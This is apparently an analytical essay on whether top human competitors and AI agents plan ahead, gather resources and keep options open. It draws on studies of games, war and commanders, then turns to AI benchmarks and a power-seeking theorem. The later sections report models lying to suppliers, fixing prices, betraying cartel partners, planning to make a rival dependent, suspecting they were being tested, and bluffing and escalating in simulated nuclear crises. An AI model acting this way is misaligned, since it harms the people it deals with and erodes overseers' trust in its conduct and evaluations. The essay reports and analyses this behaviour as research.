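People also keep options open when they would do better to let them go. Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely showed this with a computer game in *Keeping Doors Open* (2004). Players saw three doors and had 100 clicks. Clicking a door took them into a room, and each further click there earned a small random amount of money. Moving to another room used up a click.

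All three doors stayed open for some players, while for others, a door they ignored shrank and disappeared after 15 clicks elsewhere. The rooms paid about the same on average, so players gained nothing by switching once they had looked around. Yet players with shrinking doors kept rushing back to save them. They did so even when one click would bring back a door that had disappeared, so there was no need to save it in advance. Players with shrinking doors earned about 15% less than the others, according to Ariely's account in *Predictably Irrational* (2008).

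A player who compared the consequences of each click would have let the doors close. An extra option is worth something only if it might turn out better than what the person already has, just as an extra legal move helps a chess player only if it might be the best one. The players who kept the most options open were therefore planning worse than those who let the doors close. Company founders may do the same when they keep a failing product alive in case its market recovers. If so, researchers who count the options a founder keeps open could mistake reluctance to lose things for foresight.

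## Planning and material strength in war

War has fewer artificial limits than any of the contests discussed so far. No rule requires the two armies to start with equal forces or limits their time to decide, and a state that loses badly may cease to exist. Amodei's critics would therefore expect planning and resources to have their full effect in war.

War is also the hardest of these contests to learn from. Lindley and Schildkraut counted only 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991, while a professional playing eight online poker tables at once plays that many hands in under half an hour. Opponents also study past wars and adapt, so a manoeuvre that wins one war may lead to disaster in the next. And commanders mostly don't choose their resources, because they inherit their armies from the state. If the side with more tanks wins, we learn that tanks are useful, but not whether good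 generals make a special effort to get them.

### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much an advantage in numbers should be worth. He imagined a battle in which everyone can shoot at any enemy, so each side loses people at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it.

Call the two sides' numbers *A* and *B*, and suppose all the fighters are equally good. In a short time *A* falls by *kB* and *B* falls by *kA*, where *k* is a small number that reflects how well they shoot. *A*² then falls by about 2*A* × *kB*, and *B*² falls by about 2*B* × *kA*. These are the same amount, so throughout the battle

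*A*² − *B*² = constant.

If 1,000 fighters meet 800, the constant is 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000. When the last of the 800 falls, the square of the winners' number is still 360,000, so 600 are left. The winners start with only 25% more people but lose half as many as they kill. Their advantage grows during the battle, and by the time they are down to 700, the smaller side has 361.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 fighters who meet smaller forces, and how much more effective each member of the smaller force would have to be for a draw.

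| Size of smaller force | Survivors among the 1,000 | Effectiveness needed for a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 436 | 1.2 times |
| 800 | 600 | 1.6 times |
| 500 | 866 | 4 times |
| 250 | 968 | 16 times |

If the law held, skill could seldom make up for a serious lack of troops, and armies would have a strong reason to gather their forces before fighting. Two equal forces of 1,000 would destroy each other. But if one arrived as two groups of 500, an hour apart, the other would beat both groups and have 707 people left.

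Lanchester also proposed a linear law for fights in which people meet one at a time, as in a narrow pass. Each side then loses the same number, so a force of 1,000 that wipes out a force of 800 has 200 left.

### How badly the law fits real battles

In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the square law to the Battle of Iwo Jima, and the law became the default for estimating losses in large modern battles. According to Stymfal (2022), few people have checked whether other equations would fit that battle equally well. Engel had daily figures for American losses but not for Japanese ones, so his data couldn't rule out many alternatives.

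Battles with better records have not supported the law. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the whole German offensive of December 1944 and included air attacks, but neither the square nor the linear law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, added daily data from Kursk, the 1943 tank battle. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests, including theirs, none of which established the square law. The institute has its own combat model to promote, but other researchers ran eight of the nine tests without its knowledge.

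The linear law sometimes fits losses better than the square law. Thomas Lucas and John Dinges looked only at the forces actually fighting each day at Kursk, and found that the linear law accounted for 62% of the variation in losses and the square law for 29%. A third version, in which a side's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's, accounted for 54%.

The oddest result comes from Daniel Willard, who in 1962 studied battles from several centuries. The Dupuy Institute (2018) gives his equation, which in simplified form is

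own losses / enemy losses = *E* × (enemy size / own size)^*g*,

where *E* reflects how effective the two sides are. Lanchester's laws require *g* to lie between 0 and 1. Willard's estimates ranged from −0.27 to −0.87, mostly around −0.5. At −0.5, an army outnumbered two to one by equally effective troops would lose only about 70% as many people as its enemy.

A small army usually avoids battle unless it has better troops or a strong position, so the outnumbered armies in the records are unusually formidable. Large armies also often can't get all their soldiers close enough to fight. For these reasons, Willard's result doesn't show that extra soldiers are a handicap, but it does make it hard to maintain that the larger army wins simply by wearing the other down.

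### Wealth and the way armies fight

Researchers also disagree about whether resources predict who wins whole wars. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared national wealth, democracy and military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states, and found that relative military capability was the strongest and most consistent. Lindley and Schildkraut found that relative power is often a poor predictor.

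The political scientist Michael Beckley has a good explanation for weak results of this kind. When one side is obviously stronger, the other usually gives way without a war. Most wars that do happen are ones both sides thought they could win, for example because the weaker side was more determined. This is a form of range restriction, so power could have little correlation with who wins wars even if it matters enormously in disputes between states.

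Beckley (2010) therefore looked at 381 battles since 1900 and measured performance by the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. The side from the country with the higher income per person consistently did better, even after he controlled for the numbers of troops, tanks, guns and aircraft. Education and culture, which other researchers had credited, no longer predicted performance once he included income. Military spending per soldier still did when he controlled only for income, but not when he added all the other factors.

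Beckley thinks rich countries do better because they make more reliable equipment, can repair it, and can afford to train people to use it. In the mid-1930s Italy spent more on its armed forces than Britain, France or the United States, but it had a weak industrial base and entered the Second World War with obsolete tanks and aircraft.

This supports the idea that resources are useful for many purposes, since countries mostly didn't grow rich in order to win battles. It gives less support to stockpiling, because a government that buys all the weapons it can may do worse than one that spent the money on industry twenty years earlier.

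Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces matters more than what they have. Modern weapons kill almost anyone who moves in the open, and the armies that survive use what he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, take cover and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and commanders keep reserves and defend in depth. One of his cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when three British armoured divisions attacked after an enormous air bombardment and failed to break through a much weaker German force defending in depth.

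Biddle found that the usual measures of material strength predicted outcomes about as well as a coin toss. Beckley objected that Biddle had compared casualty ratios, which reflect the quality of an army, with measures of total resources, which reflect its size. A country with a huge, badly equipped army may win but suffer terrible casualties.

Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz (2012) tested Biddle's argument statistically in *What Determines Military Victory?* They classified how armies had fought in past wars and found that those that used the modern system were more likely to win, even after allowing for material strength. This is useful support, but the halo effect could bias the classification, because judging whether an army dispersed and coordinated properly depends on accounts by historians who knew who had won. Beckley and Biddle may also both be right, because the modern system requires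 a lot of training, which rich countries can afford.

If Biddle is right, much of an army's skill consists of learned policies that were mostly planned long before the battle. For example, armies took several years of the First World War to work out how to move under covering fire, and soldiers practise it until they do it without thinking.

None of these theories forecasts well. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the best available estimate of American losses was three times too high, and most estimates were more than ten times too high. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2018), Biddle acknowledged that predictions based on how forces are used also have a poor record. He added that nobody has found empirical support for the common rule that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender.

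### Long plans in 1914 and 1944

The historian O'Neill (1999) puts preparation first among seven factors that determined how useful force was to states in the twentieth century. He writes that many of those who started wars knew they were relatively weak and tried to make up for it by preparing intensely.

Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff who won the wars of 1866 and 1870, planned closely up to first contact with the enemy, while he controlled most of what happened, and loosely after it. He planned the movement of his armies by railway in great detail because he thought a mistake in the first deployment could hardly be put right later in the campaign. He also wrote that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, which people often quote as an argument against planning.

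The Allied landings in Normandy on 6 June 1944 show how well a long plan can work. Detailed planning began in the spring of 1943. The Allies built artificial harbours, persuaded the Germans to expect an attack near Calais, and put about 156,000 people ashore on the first day. Much still went wrong. On Omaha Beach most of the bombs missed the defences and many of the amphibious tanks sank, so small groups of soldiers had to find their own way up the bluffs. The Allies had meant to take Caen on the first day but needed more than a month. They still reached the Seine about two weeks ahead of their 90-day schedule.

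Germany's plan for 1914 failed. The army meant to sweep through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, which it expected to mobilise slowly. The Belgians damaged their railways, supplies fell behind, and the army on the German right turned east before it reached Paris, which exposed its flank. The French and British attacked at the Marne in September, and the Germans retreated.

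The depth of Germany's planning for 1914 also reduced its options. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly hoped that France would stay out of the war and wanted to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Moltke's nephew, told him that nobody could improvise such a deployment. Giving up options can help when it deters an opponent, as it does for a cinema with a lease it can't break, but Germany's plan was secret, so it couldn't deter anyone.

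We can't tell from these two cases how much planning helped, because the Allies in 1944 controlled the sea and the air and could have survived mistakes that the Germans in 1914 could not.

States that start wars offer a rough statistical check on whether planning helps, since they choose the moment and have usually had more time to prepare. In Lindley and Schildkraut's data, they won 55% of wars overall, but only 43% of the 47 wars since 1900 and 33% of the 23 since 1945. This implies they won roughly three-quarters of the wars before 1900. Lindley and Schildkraut attribute the decline to increasing miscalculation. The chance to plan the opening of a war has not recently been enough to win it, but we don't know how these states would have done if they had waited to be attacked.

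### Whether strategy explains who wins

A more radical view is that strategy hardly affects the outcome. The political scientist Betts (2000) examined ten arguments for this view in *Is Strategy an Illusion?* He defined strategy as a plan for using military means to achieve political ends.

One argument is that strategies are judged in hindsight, by their results. Winston Churchill's decision to fight on in 1940 looks brilliant now, but it succeeded largely because the Soviet Union and the United States later entered the war, and he couldn't count on either. If they had stayed out, historians might call it a reckless gamble. Another argument is that war is too complicated for anyone to work out how an action will lead to a result. The enemy may also misread a threat, and large militaries tend to carry out the plan they have practised, whatever the leader intended.

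Betts accepted much of this, and thought the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy successfully were "weak at best". But he replied that war is not always chaotic, and that some gambles are more reasonable than others before anyone knows the result. A leader who gives up on strategy still has to use force, but has no reason to expect it to achieve anything. Betts recommended simple strategies, because more can go wrong with complicated ones.

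If a plan needs every step to work and each step has a 90% chance of working, a three-step plan succeeds 73% of the time and a ten-step plan only 35% of the time. A general has to guess the result of each step, while a chess player can work through ten plies knowing exactly what each move does to the board. A good consequentialist might well commit to shorter plans in war than in chess, so a short war plan is poor evidence of shallow thinking.

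### How commanders make decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how experienced people make quick decisions, starting with fire officers. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 commanders with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult fires they had recently fought. The interviews covered 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. Commanders showed signs of comparing two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, they recognised the situation as typical and knew the usual response.

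Military planners behaved in much the same way. *Strategies of Decision Making* (Klein, 1989) describes a five-hour exercise in which the planning staff of an army brigade made 27 decisions. About 20 of these took less than a minute, and only one showed any sign that the staff had compared options. For example, the operations officer wanted to slow an enemy advance by laying mines where the road passed through a wood. Colleagues pointed out that nobody there could direct artillery onto the halted enemy, and that the mines they could scatter from a distance wouldn't work among trees. The officer considered open ground only after hearing these objections. No one listed the possible sites and scored them, although army doctrine recommended doing so.

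Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making. It works as follows:

1. The commander recognises what kind of situation this is, which suggests a typical action.
2. The commander imagines carrying out that action here.
3. If it would work, the commander does it.
4. If it would nearly work, the commander adjusts it. If it wouldn't work at all, the commander turns to the next most typical action.

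Commanders consider consequences even though they seldom compare options, because the second step is a search through possible futures. In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, Klein (2008) describes the method as a blend of intuition and deliberate analysis. Commanders look ahead along one line at a time, much as the Swiss chess masters started from fewer first moves than weaker players. Klein and others also found that the first moves chess players think of are much better than chance.

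Experience seems to make people deliberate less about their options. Klein estimated that experienced people handle 50% to 80% of non-routine decisions by recognition, and over 90% if routine decisions are included. For novices, the share can fall to 40%. But experienced people think more than novices about what is going on. This partly supports what Amodei's defenders said about experts and novices.

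The evidence has some weaknesses, because the fire commanders described their thoughts from memory and rarely saw themselves as choosing, so the interviewers had to infer many of the options. Klein and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking first about deliberate comparisons and looking for other explanations only when they found none. They also picked the commanders for their experience rather than their results, so the study can't show whether the best commanders compare options more or less often than average ones.

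Unlike a fire, an enemy can study a commander's habits and prepare an ambush. Klein himself warns that recognition can't guarantee the best action, and that this matters especially when people need to anticipate an opponent and prepare for the worst case.

In a later planning procedure based on recognition, the commander picks one course of action early and the staff spend their time testing and improving it. The *Military Review* article *The Recognition-Primed Decision Model* reports a Swedish comparison of this procedure with the standard army one. Planning was about 20% faster, and the plans were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation. The Swedish army adopted a variant of the procedure. Speed is valuable when the enemy is also planning, but the comparison did not test either set of plans in battle.

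### Time spans and promotion

Klein studied decisions made in minutes, whereas the psychologist Elliott Jaques was interested in work that takes years. Jaques proposed measuring a job by its time span, the longest period over which the person doing it must carry a task through on their own judgement. A junior clerk might have a time span of a few weeks, while the head of a very large organisation might have one of twenty years or more. Jaques believed that people also differ in how far ahead they can organise their work, and that this capacity limits how high they can usefully rise.

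If Jaques was right, this would be about the most direct evidence that leaders at the top plan further ahead. The US Army Research Institute took up the idea in the 1980s. Jaques and colleagues interviewed three-star and four-star generals for the institute, and the generals described work that reached ten years or more ahead.

That finding is partly true by definition. A general responsible for replacing the army's tanks has to think fifteen years ahead because tanks take that long to develop, as would anyone else in the job. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the job than about the person who holds it.

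In a 1988 report for the institute, Gillian Stamp used a structured interview to predict what level of work each person would be able to handle. Her predictions agreed well with the levels they had reached years later. But they were company managers, and promotion is not the same as performance. Senior managers may promote people who talk about the distant future because those people sound like them. Stephen Zaccaro reviewed this research for the institute in 1996 and found better support for the claim that higher posts demand longer time frames than for the claim that people with longer time frames do better in them.

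No study of this kind measured officers' time spans before a war and then compared how they fought. An army could do this fairly cheaply by testing all its majors, but it might have to wait a long time for a war in which to compare them.

### Ranking generals by their results

Comparing the best generals with good ones requires first identifying the best. Ethan Arsht attempted this in *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it* (2017), using a statistic from baseball that estimates how many more games a team wins with a certain player than with an ordinary replacement.

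Arsht collected data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia. He used the sizes of the two armies to estimate the chance that an ordinary general would have won each battle. A general with a 30% chance of winning gains 0.7 points for a victory and loses 0.3 for a defeat. A general's score is the sum of these points over a career.

Napoleon came first with 16.7 points, more than twice as many as Julius Caesar in second place. He won 38 of his 43 battles. A general with an even chance in every battle would do that well in about one in eight million careers of that length, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation.

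Adjusting for army size barely changed Napoleon's score, though. If every battle had been fought at even odds, his 38 wins and 5 losses would have given him 16.5 points, almost exactly what he got. His score is essentially his wins minus his losses, divided by two. A long career also allows a higher total. Alexander the Great had a better record per battle, winning all nine of his listed battles, but nine victories at even odds are worth only 4.5 points.

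Arsht's method adjusts for the number of troops and attributes every other influence on a battle's result to the general. Napoleon had a large conscript army, capable marshals and an organisation that his enemies took years to copy. Baseball statisticians can compare a player's results with different teammates because players change teams, but generals seldom change armies. Generals also have some say in when to fight, and those who lose early may not get a second command. Napoleon's score hardly reflects his greatest failure, the 1812 invasion of Russia, because most of the army he took there died of hunger, cold and disease, outside the battles on the list.

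Few other generals fought often enough to rank with any confidence. Generals in Arsht's data fought about 1.5 battles on average. Robert E. Lee fought 27, the second most, and finished with a negative score. Even if every battle were a fair and independent test, it would take about 150 battles to reliably tell a general who wins 60% of the time from one who wins half.

The ranking also contains no information about how the generals thought. A historian could search the surviving orders and letters of the highest-ranked generals and their less successful colleagues for plans written before battle, and compare them. Memories of victory could not have influenced those plans, but the historian would still be choosing the top generals from a ranking that doesn't separate a general's skill from the strength of the army.

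## How AI systems plan when they compete

Researchers can study how an AI system makes a decision much more directly than historians can study a general's thinking, which they have to reconstruct from orders and letters. Many language models, the systems behind chatbots, write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can also set the same model to think for longer or, unlike with a human player, delete part of its reasoning and make it choose again from the same position.

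However, the written reasoning may not determine the choice. A model can write down a long line of moves and then pick a move for some simpler reason.

### Written look-ahead in four-in-a-row

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues had used to estimate how far ahead people plan. The tournament had 27 language models, counting a model at two effort settings as two entrants. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404.

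Fourteen entrants revealed their full reasoning, which gave the researchers 9,696 written deliberations. They used another model, GPT-5, to turn each one into a search tree, which lists the moves the player considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies and so on. A person also built trees by hand for 140 of the deliberations. GPT-5's tree had the same depth as the person's in 98.6% of these cases and matched it completely in 75%.

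Entrants with larger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B played at both medium and high effort, and it searched more and won more at high effort. Nothing else about the model changed, so the extra thinking presumably helped.

The trees were wide but shallow. Entrants looked about 1.8 plies ahead on average, and the deepest searcher averaged 3.5, compared with 4 to 6 for people. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the human ones come from a model fitted to people's moves, not from written reasoning. Among the 14 entrants, those that considered more first moves tended to win more often. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves, depth made no detectable difference to win rate. But wide searchers also tended to search deeper, and a comparison of 14 entrants could easily miss a real benefit from depth.

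The researchers then tested whether the deeper parts of the tree affected which move the model chose. Suppose a model considers two moves. The first leads to a position that looks worth 5, but the model also writes down a reply that lowers it to −3. The second looks worth 2, and the best reply lowers it to 1. A player who uses the whole tree picks the second move, while a short-sighted player who ignores the replies picks the first.

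The short-sighted rule predicted moves better than the whole-tree rule for every model with enough data. When only one rule was correct, it was the short-sighted rule 1,236 times and the whole-tree rule 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite in people.

The short-sighted rule still includes some foresight, because its score for a position counts the opponent's unfinished rows. A model that has learned to give a low score to positions where the opponent has three pieces in a row can avoid losing on the next turn without simulating that turn. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

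Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and made them choose again. When they deleted only the final statement of the decision, the models changed their move at most 2.1% of the time. When they also deleted everything about the chosen move, the three models changed their move 32%, 39% and 60% of the time. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the models returned to their original choice in at least 95% of cases. Putting back the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

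The written reasoning does affect which move the model chooses, but the reasoning beyond the first move hardly seems to matter. However, a paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a judgment the model reached by looking further ahead, and deleting that analysis afterwards wouldn't remove its influence on the judgment.

Ignoring deep branches may be sensible because errors compound. If a model works out each new position correctly 80% of the time, it gets a four-ply line right only 41% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons the models ignore deep branches: these compounding errors, and an inability to pass values back up a long tree.

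*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a newer study of language models trained on noughts and crosses, found errors of this kind. In one example, the model plans a move and predicts that it will win after its opponent replies on a square that is already full. Only two squares are empty, and the opponent wins next turn whichever one the model takes, so the move still counts as optimal. The study concludes that the models probably respond to features of the prompt instead of searching through real positions.

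Much stronger models have appeared since Chen and colleagues' tournament, and they may make better use of the reasoning they write out. Outsiders can't easily check this with the same method, because the companies behind many leading models release only summaries of that reasoning.

### Chess networks that don't search

Two chess results from 2024 make it harder to say what counts as planning. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 10 million games to train a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions and possible moves. Stockfish is a chess program that searches through future positions. The network played whichever move it rated highest, without examining any future positions, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

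Stockfish had done the looking ahead during the network's training. The network is a learned policy that compresses a huge amount of earlier planning, like Pluribus's blueprint or a master's memorised openings. In completely won positions, it sometimes made aimless moves because it rated many moves as practically certain to win and had no plan for finishing the game.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero can look ahead internally even without a search program attached. They gave the network puzzles and altered its internal activity at particular squares. Changing the activity at squares that would matter two moves later often disrupted its choice of the current move. In positions with one clear best line, they could also predict from the network's activity, with 92%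 accuracy, which move it would choose after the opponent's reply.

Diogo Cruz extended this work in 2025 and found signs that the network uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Someone who saw only its instant moves would probably have attributed them to habit alone, so explicit planning is harder to distinguish from a learned policy in a network than in the example of the two drivers.

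Search can still make AI systems better at games. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2025), John Schultz and colleagues trained language models to predict the results of moves reliably and to use those predictions in search, and the models became much stronger at chess and other board games. This fits the idea that Chen and colleagues' entrants ignored deep branches partly because they couldn't picture them accurately.

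### A year with a vending machine

Four-in-a-row gives players nothing to save, so it can't show much about resource accumulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, each model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email and set prices. Some suppliers cheat and others go out of business.

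The model's instructions are to maximise its profits and bank balance, and they state that Andon Labs will judge it solely on its closing balance. Money is therefore the final goal, as it is for a billionaire who simply likes being rich, and a model that accumulates it is only following instructions. Lying and price-fixing are better evidence of consequential planning because neither is part of the goal, although an instruction to maximise a single number gives models a reason to try both.

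Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports September results for models that ran a vending machine alone, and describes how the models behaved. Some of the behaviour it describes comes from the Arena, a version of the benchmark in which several models run machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
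| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers but refused to fix prices |

Some of the lies took deliberate work. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had access to the true figure or had clearly made the number up.

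GPT-6 Astra made the most money and did not lie, so a top score doesn't require lying, but the results don't show whether lying helps. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, was more honest and less profitable than the models before it. But these models differ in many ways besides honesty. A better test would run one model many times, with and without an instruction to tell the truth.

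The top scorers tend to be persistent. They keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and they get good prices by bargaining or by finding better suppliers. Looking for other suppliers also gives them alternatives if a trusted supplier closes, which can happen at any time.

Too much caution seems to hurt performance. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. It placed small orders, which protected its cash but didn't qualify for wholesale prices. It also recognised the test, remembered details from the paper about the test, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. Its behaviour may therefore reflect how it acts when it thinks it is being tested more than how it would run a shop.

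### Price-fixing and betrayal in the Arena

The Arena is closer to the contests among people. The models can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in July. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to sell drinks, which cost all three $1.50 a bottle, for no less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

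Sol cut its price by one cent, out of a 65-cent profit, to attract its rivals' customers. This takes only a little forecasting, since a seller who looked further ahead would expect the others to cut their prices too. Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed closely by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000, according to TechFeed. Kimi K3 made about $3,200.

In the September round, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and none of the three models colluded. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, while the other two each made about $8,000. Claude Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it each time. The winners within a few months therefore included a model that colluded and betrayed its partners and one that did not collude.

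Claude Fable 5 came closest to seeking power as a means to an end. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Control over a rival's supplies is useful well beyond the next sale, so this fits the definition of resource accumulation. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Yet its successor, Fable 5.1, averaged only $5,422 when it played alone, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's result, so such schemes don't guarantee that later versions will succeed.

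### Fifteen real businesses

Andon Labs has since moved from simulated to real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent a business and try to make a profit from actual customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses at the end of November, with $1,000 for each.

All 15 businesses lost money, so a model that did nothing would have won. GPT-6.2 Astra won with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales but lost about $203 per business, and Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost about $256.

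The winner kept more of its resources only because it spent so little. Over 77 hours, an advertisement that brings customers next month is a pure loss. A ranking over such a short period favours caution, much as a ranking over ten coin flips favours recklessness. A year-long contest might well have a different winner.

### Plans that agents don't carry out in Civilization

Civilization VI is a strategy game in which players spend hundreds of turns building cities, trading, doing research and fighting. They can win in six ways, including conquest, science and the spread of culture. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had language models play 23 full games against the game's own computer opponents. The models won three, all through science.

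The models received a playbook with instructions to write down their plans for the next five to ten turns, so researchers could compare plans with actions, which they can rarely do with founders. In a sample of 142 commitments, such as founding a second city, the models carried out about 58% within ten turns, counting partly completed commitments as half. Allowing twenty turns raised this only to 63%. Some of the rest may have been sensible changes of plan, which the measure doesn't distinguish from forgetting.

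Under the playbook, the models were also supposed to check every 20 turns whether a rival was about to win, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats, they didn't check during the last 20 turns, although a check would have revealed the threat. Unlike a person, who sees the map and its warnings all the time, a model sees only the information it requests.

Wilkinson describes a game in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) in which the agent had the best trade network on the map and had earned more than any rival. But it failed to look for danger, and French culture spread for about a hundred turns before the agent noticed. With few options left, it built two nuclear weapons and destroyed Toulouse, but France still won.

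These games are weak evidence about resource accumulation because the playbook recommends expansion. It advises players to have four or five cities by turn 100, and usually to spend gold above 500 if they have no specific plan for it. A model that follows this advice isn't discovering the value of resources for itself. In a status report that Wilkinson reproduces from turn 150 of one game, the agent has 628 gold and only three cities. It may have been saving for something, or it may have neglected to spend its gold. The study includes only three wins, which is too few to show whether the winners saved more or kept more options open.

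### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. These are the records against other models:

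| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would show restraint and did, so its opponents learned that they could safely push it. With a deadline, it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. A leader who faces certain defeat next turn has little to lose from a gamble, like a fund manager who is behind and doesn't fear being fired. GPT-5.2 could therefore have changed its behaviour in response to consequences. But there were few games, and the deadlines came with different stories about what was at stake, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

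GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, despite having the larger nuclear force, because its opponents didn't expect it to use that force. Payne considers this a challenge to theories that predict the stronger state will win.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best overall record. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels it acted more aggressively than announced 70% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash matched its announcements only half the time overall and had the worst record, so unreliability by itself was not an advantage. In GPT-5.2's most dramatic surprise, it announced a large nuclear campaign in a final turn and chose exactly that, but it had backed down so often before that Gemini expected something milder. A random accident then turned the campaign into all-out war.

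The models kept some options open and ignored others. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened all-out nuclear war in most games but never started one, which would have been the hardest step to reverse. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. A player who valued its future options might sometimes give up a little territory to avoid a fight it was likely to lose.

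The game encouraged bluffing by requiring a public announcement and a private action every turn, though Payne describes the deception as spontaneous. The instructions also encouraged some of the aggression. They described one leader as unpredictable, and some scenarios warned that "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude Sonnet 4 cited as a reason to press its advantage. Researchers could replay the same crises with neutral leaders and without the warning to find out how much of the escalation came from the models themselves.

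## Whether evidence from human winners carries over to powerful AI agents

The AI agents in these contests lost money in real businesses and failed to notice rivals who were about to win, so they are a poor guide to agents that could beat any human competitor. Human champions may be a better guide, since they are among the most effective agents on record. But it takes several steps to get from champions to machines:

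1. The best human competitors plan further ahead, gather more resources and keep more options open than good competitors do.
2. These behaviours help them win, and don't just accompany winning or reflect how the contest picks its winners.
3. The same behaviours would help agents with most other goals, in most situations.
4. More capable agents are more likely to recognise this and act on it, even far beyond the human range.
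5. Powerful AI systems will choose actions because they serve a goal, and not out of habits that training happened to give them.

If all five are true, powerful AI agents will probably behave in these ways too. If one is false, the conclusion may still be true for other reasons, but the human evidence no longer supports it.

Even a very clear finding about champions should change people's minds about powerful agents only a little. Suppose someone gives the claim about powerful agents a 50% chance of being true. They think there is an 80% chance that great competitors out-plan good ones if the claim is true, and a 60% chance if it is false, since planning could help people even if AI systems turn out quite differently. With these made-up figures, finding that great competitors do out-plan good ones should raise their confidence in the claim to 57%. A reliable finding of no difference would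 lower it to 33%, but range restriction makes such a finding hard to trust.

Contests give especially weak evidence that a behaviour helps with most goals, because everyone in a contest wants the same thing. If all grandmasters protect their kings, we learn only that protecting the king helps people win at chess. Comparing different contests is a crude way to test whether a behaviour helps with other goals. Poker professionals and successful companies both keep reserves, but both are trying to make money. The founders Wasserman studied are more informative, because those who want wealth and those who want to run their own company have reason to make opposite choices about control.

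### A theorem about keeping options open

The best support for the claim about most goals is a proof by the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) shows that, in many environments, most goals favour actions that keep more options open.

An agent at a fork can go left to a single end state, where it stays for good, or right to a second junction, from which it can reach any of three other end states. We don't know what the agent wants, so we treat all four end states as equally likely to be its favourite. Three of the four are on the right, so an agent that always does what is best for its goal will go right three times in four.

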